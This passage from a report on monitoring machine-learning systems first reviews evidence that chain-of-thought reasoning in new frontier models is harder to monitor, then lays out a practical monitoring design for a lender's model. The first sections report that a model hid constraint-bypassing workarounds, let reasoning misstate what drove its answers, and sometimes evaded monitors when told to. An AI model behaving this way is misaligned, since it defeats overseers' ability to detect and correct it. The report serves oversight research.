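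*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the value of reasoning for predicting correctness changed substantially with the strength of the model reading it and with whether that model saw the prompt. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what caused the behaviour. Even advanced language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance on them. The researchers chose these tasks because reading the reasoning fails on them, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

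### Monitorability has fallen in the newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

According to the system card, monitors that saw only the reasoning or the full record did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, partly because its final answers more often mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

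Much of the decline comes from Astra writing less reasoning, often only a little and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length. Two tests still showed a gap at those lengths. In one, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented it as ordinary code organisation.

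Results for individual tests can rest on very few cases. For some tests, OpenAI requires only three examples of the behaviour to report a result, and with three examples the detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. OpenAI also traced one apparent improvement in Astra's score to two behaviours that the monitor had missed in Sol.

The decline makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra behaves better, but a fall in the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 37% would have reduced the flags by the same amount with no change in behaviour. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many serious violations are visible in the models' actions. To distinguish it from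 better behaviour, the operator needs some independently checked cases as well as the number of flags.

Astra also depends less on written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, Astra could still complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. In another test, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

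### Is the architecture to blame?

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped* design, which runs text through the same layers several times before producing each token. This lets the model do more computation without writing out its reasoning. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that models' reasoning became completely opaque.

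Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. OpenAI says it is confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control rose along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. That correlation doesn't establish what caused either change.

Experiments on smaller models give some support to the view that architecture isn't decisive for monitorability. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. They also cite the earlier MonitorBench results, in which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a version of Google's Gemma that generates text by diffusion was about as monitorable as ordinary Gemma, even though it wrote less reasoning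 in every test. But in their main experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the depth of looped models with only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to a system like Astra.

### What the other developers report

Other developers besides OpenAI have reported difficulties. Davies and Bearman write that Google DeepMind found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than past models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models. Its automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but the more powerful models have been improving on this measure.

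Davies and Bearman compared the three companies' disclosures on five topics. All three companies fully reported the benefit of reading the reasoning over watching actions, but only partly reported on access for outsiders, legibility, faithfulness, and detection. Readers can't tell from the companies' scores whose models are easiest to monitor, because the companies use different tasks and measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for common standards in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

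Most of the evidence also comes from the companies' own private tests. Outside researchers would need the raw reasoning to repeat these tests. Companies have reason to withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as evaluators working inside the companies.

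## Monitoring designs that follow, and how far they are used

The studies so far tested parts of a monitoring system separately, so an operator has to combine them without proof that they work together. The design below starts with cheap automatic checks and leaves expensive labels until later. Suppose it monitors a large lender's model that makes 10,000 predictions a day and gets 2% of them wrong.

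### Check the inputs

Data faults are easy to find, and they can distort every later check. Each day, the lender counts blank fields, impossible values, unknown categories and failed table lookups for each feature. If 2% of incomes are normally blank, chance moves that share by only about 0.14 percentage points a day, so a rise to 3% is clearly not chance. A count like this could have caught the missing anaesthesia records in the operating-room study without any labels. When a data fault caused the change in the music-streaming experiment, reweighting gave a worse estimate than assuming no change, so the lender should rule out faults before estimating accuracy.

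A monitor should log changes in the distribution of valid values but usually not raise an alarm, because the standard tests also react to harmless shifts. The log is still useful because these changes can reveal bad batches. On the heart disease records, a classifier that distinguished new inputs from old ones flagged 98% of the bad batches of 50, while D3M flagged 69%.

### Send the least certain predictions to a person

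Softmax confidence is a sensible default for scoring individual predictions, since Jaeger and colleagues found no method that consistently beat it. Suppose a monitor flags every prediction with confidence below a threshold, which catches 60% of errors but also flags 5% of correct predictions. If the model makes 10,000 predictions a day and 200 are wrong, staff review 610 cases, of which 120 are errors and 490 are correct. Reviewing 610 random cases would turn up about 12 errors.

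Those two rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.91 if the scores of right and wrong predictions follow normal distributions with equal spread. The table holds that AUC fixed and varies the threshold and the model's error rate.

| Model's error rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cases flagged | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 60% | 610 | 120 (20%) |
| 2% | 1% | 33% | 165 | 67 (41%) |
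| 0.2% | 5% | 60% | 511 | 12 (2%) |
| 0.2% | 1% | 33% | 107 | 7 (6%) |

When errors are rare, even a strict threshold sends staff mostly correct predictions. A very accurate model may need this kind of review only where an error is costly, such as on large loans. The ranking can also get worse. If the AUC fell to 0.71, as it did on tissue images from a new hospital, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 19% of the errors.

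The benefit also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they correct 70% of the wrong predictions they see and overturn 5% of the right ones, they remove 84 errors and add about 25, so the day's total falls from 200 to about 141. If they overturned 17% of the right ones instead, the benefit would disappear. Reviewers who know no more than the model are unlikely to be this accurate, since Zhang and colleagues' participants did worse than the model even on its least confident predictions.

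### Raise an alarm over a window

The same confidence scores can reveal a fall in accuracy over time. At a fixed threshold, the lender expects 610 flags a day, and that number varies by about 24 by chance, so a day with 700 flags deserves investigation. If the lender instead reviews the 610 least certain cases every day, the workload stays steady, but the number of flags can no longer show that something has changed.

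To set the alarm level, the lender takes data from before release that the model didn't train on and counts the flags on each day. A level exceeded on 1% of those days would give three or four false alarms a year. The lender should use real days, not random draws from the whole period. Random draws mix weekends with weekdays and December with June, so they vary less than real days and make the alarm level too low.

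This ordinary variation can hide a shift. In his fraud experiment, Solozobov converted the model's uncertainty into a signal between 0 and 1, where lower values meant a larger change from the first month. Over the next five months, with no artificial shift, the signal ranged from 0.58 to 0.72. Adding noise to three features lowered it by less than 0.01 in the month with the mildest noise and by 0.18 in the month with the strongest, and only that last drop was larger than the ordinary range.

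The best window length depends on the number of predictions and the kind of change. Suppose a slow shift raises the share of flagged cases from 6.1% to 6.5%. With 10,000 predictions a day, the rise reaches three standard errors in a little over three days. A hospital with 200 predictions a day would need more than five months. Long windows make small changes visible but dilute sudden ones, since a one-day fault makes up a thirtieth of a monthly window. An operator can run daily and monthly windows together, with a stricter alarm level for each so that total false alarms don't double.

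A more elaborate uncertainty estimate may not improve the alarm. Winter and colleagues fed the entropy of a network's predictions to a change detector and found that a plain network worked about as well as dropout or an ensemble.

### Use attributions to find the cause

Attributions are more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one, because no experiment has shown that adding them to an uncertainty monitor catches more failures. The lender can run the explanation-shift detector on 1,000 old applications and 1,000 from the alarm period. In Mougan and colleagues' experiment, the detector's largest coefficients belonged to the two features whose correlation had changed.

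The result is a list of features to investigate. If debt is at the top, the lender can compare branches and software versions to see where the recorded debts changed. A normal-looking list doesn't rule out a failure, because Zafar and colleagues saw a forest lose 10 points of AUC while its top five features stayed in the same order.

Once labels arrive, loss attributions give stronger evidence because they explain the model's error. They revealed the swapped operating rooms and the change in how long ablations took.

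These explanations are for the engineers. The trials with people give little reason to show them to staff who review individual cases, because explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

### Label a small random sample

None of the label-free checks can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so the lender needs some correct answers even when no other signal indicates a problem.

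The usual formula for the number of labels, at 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where p is the expected accuracy and e the margin of error. Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 3 points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 labels. The number hardly depends on how many predictions the model makes, so a busy lender and a medium-sized hospital need about the same sample. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many.

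A margin of 3 percentage points is too coarse for the lender's model, which is wrong only 2% of the time. But 384 labels a month can show whether the error rate has doubled. At 2%, the sample contains about 8 errors on average. If the lender raises an alarm at 13 or more, a false alarm occurs in about 5% of months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm is raised in about three months out of four.

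Repeating this test every month gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Solozobov recommends sequential tests, which stay valid however often the operator looks at the results, although his own experiment uses fixed thresholds. In one such test, the lender starts with a score of 1. Each error in the sample multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02, which is 2, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. If the error rate is still 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 400 labels on average. A long period with few errors drives the score towards zero and delays a later alarm, so the lender has to restart the test now and then, which allows some extra false alarms.

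The sample has to include confident predictions. At the review threshold, 20% of the flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the rest, so using labels from reviewed cases alone would greatly overstate the error rate and miss the errors the model makes with confidence. If the reviews produce reliable labels for all flagged cases, the lender can use all 384 extra labels on unflagged cases and combine the two groups' error rates in proportion to group size. This cuts the standard error from about 0.7 to 0.4 percentage points.

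Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. In the NIST report, Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to reply.

Some labels are still delayed or missing. The lender has to wait a year to learn whether a loan is fully repaid, and it can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them anyway. It can get an earlier signal by comparing loans at the same age, for example the share that default within three months this year and last year. That comparison assumes that the timing of defaults hasn't changed.

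The model can also alter its own labels. Naveed and colleagues cite a source on this problem in medicine, where predictions influence treatment. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors respond with a treatment that saves her, the prediction will look wrong in the records. If a hospital retrains the model on such records, the model may then classify similar patients as safe without the treatment.

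### Retrain, repair or withdraw

The response depends on the cause. If software has filled missing incomes with zeros, the lender should repair the software and rerun the affected predictions. A model retrained on the faulty records would rely on the fault and get worse once the software was fixed. Before choosing a response, the lender can reproduce the fault on old labelled data, as the music-streaming researchers did, and measure how much accuracy a repair would recover.

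If the applicants have changed, retraining requires labels for the new kind of applicant. Until those arrive, the lender can have staff assess that group and keep using the model for everyone else. After a concept shift, retraining requires recent labels, because labels from before the change can make the new model less accurate. If the labelled sample shows that the model now does worse than the process it replaced, the lender should withdraw the model while looking for the cause.

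Retraining at equal intervals, the control in Winter and colleagues' study, achieved almost nine tenths of the gain from retraining at alarms. A lender with a steady supply of labels could therefore retrain on a schedule and keep alarms for sudden changes. It should test each new model beside the old one before switching, which Solozobov describes as standard practice among large payment processors. He also reports that strict checks at financial institutions can mean six months or more pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it, so the lender needs a fallback it can use immediately.

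### Computing cost and shared blind spots

Running an ensemble of five models on every prediction, instead of a single model, adds 400% to the computation. A window alarm doesn't require a score for every case, so the four extra models can run on a random tenth of the predictions, which adds only 40%. The lender can use plain confidence to choose cases for review and the ensemble's disagreement to check the period as a whole.

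A second monitor is worth its cost only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 80 of the lender's 200 daily errors. If their misses are independent, the second monitor will catch about 48 of the 80 errors that the first one missed. If 70 of their misses are the same, it will catch 10. The lender can measure this overlap on old labelled errors before buying the second monitor.

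A monitor is likely to share the model's errors when it learned from the same or similar data. In the brain-scan study, all five monitoring networks repeated the detector's mistake on 23% of its errors. Language models have a similar problem. Semantic entropy is zero when every sampled answer makes the same false claim, and a second language model used as a judge may have learned that claim too. A monitor trained on different data may help, but labels from outside the system are the most reliable protection.

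### A list of signals and their blind spots

Solozobov proposes a framework for the "blind period" before labels arrive. It combines seven kinds of signal and states what each can miss.

| Signal | What it can miss or confuse | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | Concept shift that leaves the scores unchanged | Minutes to hours |
| Distribution of the inputs | Concept shift; it also reacts to harmless shifts | Almost none |
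| Uncertainty | Errors made with unchanged confidence | Almost none |
| Disagreement with other models | Any shift that affects all the models alike | Almost none |
| Manual reviews, complaints and overrides | Whether the model, a new policy or the season caused the change | Days to weeks |
| Labels that arrive early | Changes in how quickly people report outcomes | Days to weeks |
| Substitute labels from rules or outside alerts | Errors in the substitutes, which attackers may exploit | Almost none |

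The list is useful because it combines label-free signals with complaints, early labels and outside alerts, which depend at least partly on real outcomes and can therefore reveal a pure concept shift. Solozobov rates disagreement between models as moderately able to detect concept shift, but it can do so only if the inputs also change or another model has learned from newer labels. The ratings are his own judgements, and he tested only the first three kinds of signal.

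His reported detection rate of 100% for covariate shift should also be read with caution. He counted a shift as detected if the combined score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same month without the shift, which a real operator would not have. An ordinary check on the inputs would also have detected the shift, because the input signal fell to 0 in every shifted month and never went below 0.77 in the others.

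The framework also gives the evidence a "sufficiency" score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of the share of decisions with labels, the freshness of those labels, the model's measured reliability, and how well the old data represent the new. The score drops further if labels are too few or reliability is too low. Solozobov sets freshness to exp(−0.02t) after t days, which gives 0.55 after a month and 0.05 after five months. In his simulation without drift, the score fell below 0.5, his threshold for insufficient evidence, after about 32 days.

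That date follows from the decay rate he chose, so it doesn't measure how long evidence lasts. The underlying rule is still useful. An operator should decide how old the latest labelled check may become, and treat a missed check as a problem even if every other signal looks normal.

### What surveys show about practice

The published surveys suggest that few organisations follow a design like this, although neither of the two main ones measured how many do. For the NIST report of March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a larger consortium. (These add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250.)

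Participants struggled with the basic parts of the design. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and they wanted agreed baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. Participants also said the lack of good labelled data made performance hard to measure. Some didn't know what an organisation should do after it detects an anomaly, or who should act.

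Workshop participants also said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and Rao and colleagues report a shortage of qualified staff. The participants chose or accepted an invitation to discuss monitoring, so they may be better informed than most operators. The report focuses on generative AI, so it is weaker evidence about lenders and hospitals that use simpler models.

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues is closer to those uses because it excludes large language models. Its tables list the methods in 136 academic and industry sources, and a count of some of them shows that uncertainty and attributions rarely appear.

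| Method | Sources out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy measured against labels | 28 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for data drift | 19 |
| Population Stability Index | 9 |
| Uncertainty estimates, for performance, safety or trust | 8 |
| SHAP or LIME scores for data drift | 8 |

Only one source uses both uncertainty and attributions in these ways. The review left out papers that only describe a drift detector or a detector of unfamiliar inputs, so the table understates how much researchers have studied these methods. The table is a better guide to how often they become part of a wider monitoring system, up to early 2025, when the search ended.

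Naveed and colleagues also classify how each source tested its ideas. About 53% relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or mathematical analysis, and another 24% offered a solution with no evaluation beyond a small example. Only 18 sources, or 13%, reported industrial evaluations, real projects or studies with practitioners. None of these 18 is among the 15 sources that use uncertainty estimates or SHAP and LIME scores in the ways counted above. One of the 18 is a paper on LinkedIn's monitoring system, which tracks feature contributions with a measure for comparing rankings.

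Setting thresholds is also still difficult in practice. Thirteen sources list manual effort as a limitation, which for engineers typically means setting thresholds, and only one source makes preventing alert fatigue a main goal. Studies of practitioners cited by Naveed and colleagues found that teams often choose what to monitor from past incidents, intuition or trial and error. A team that works this way will probably add a check for blank fields after its first broken data feed, but it has less reason to start labelling a random sample, because it can't learn from a concept shift that no one detects.
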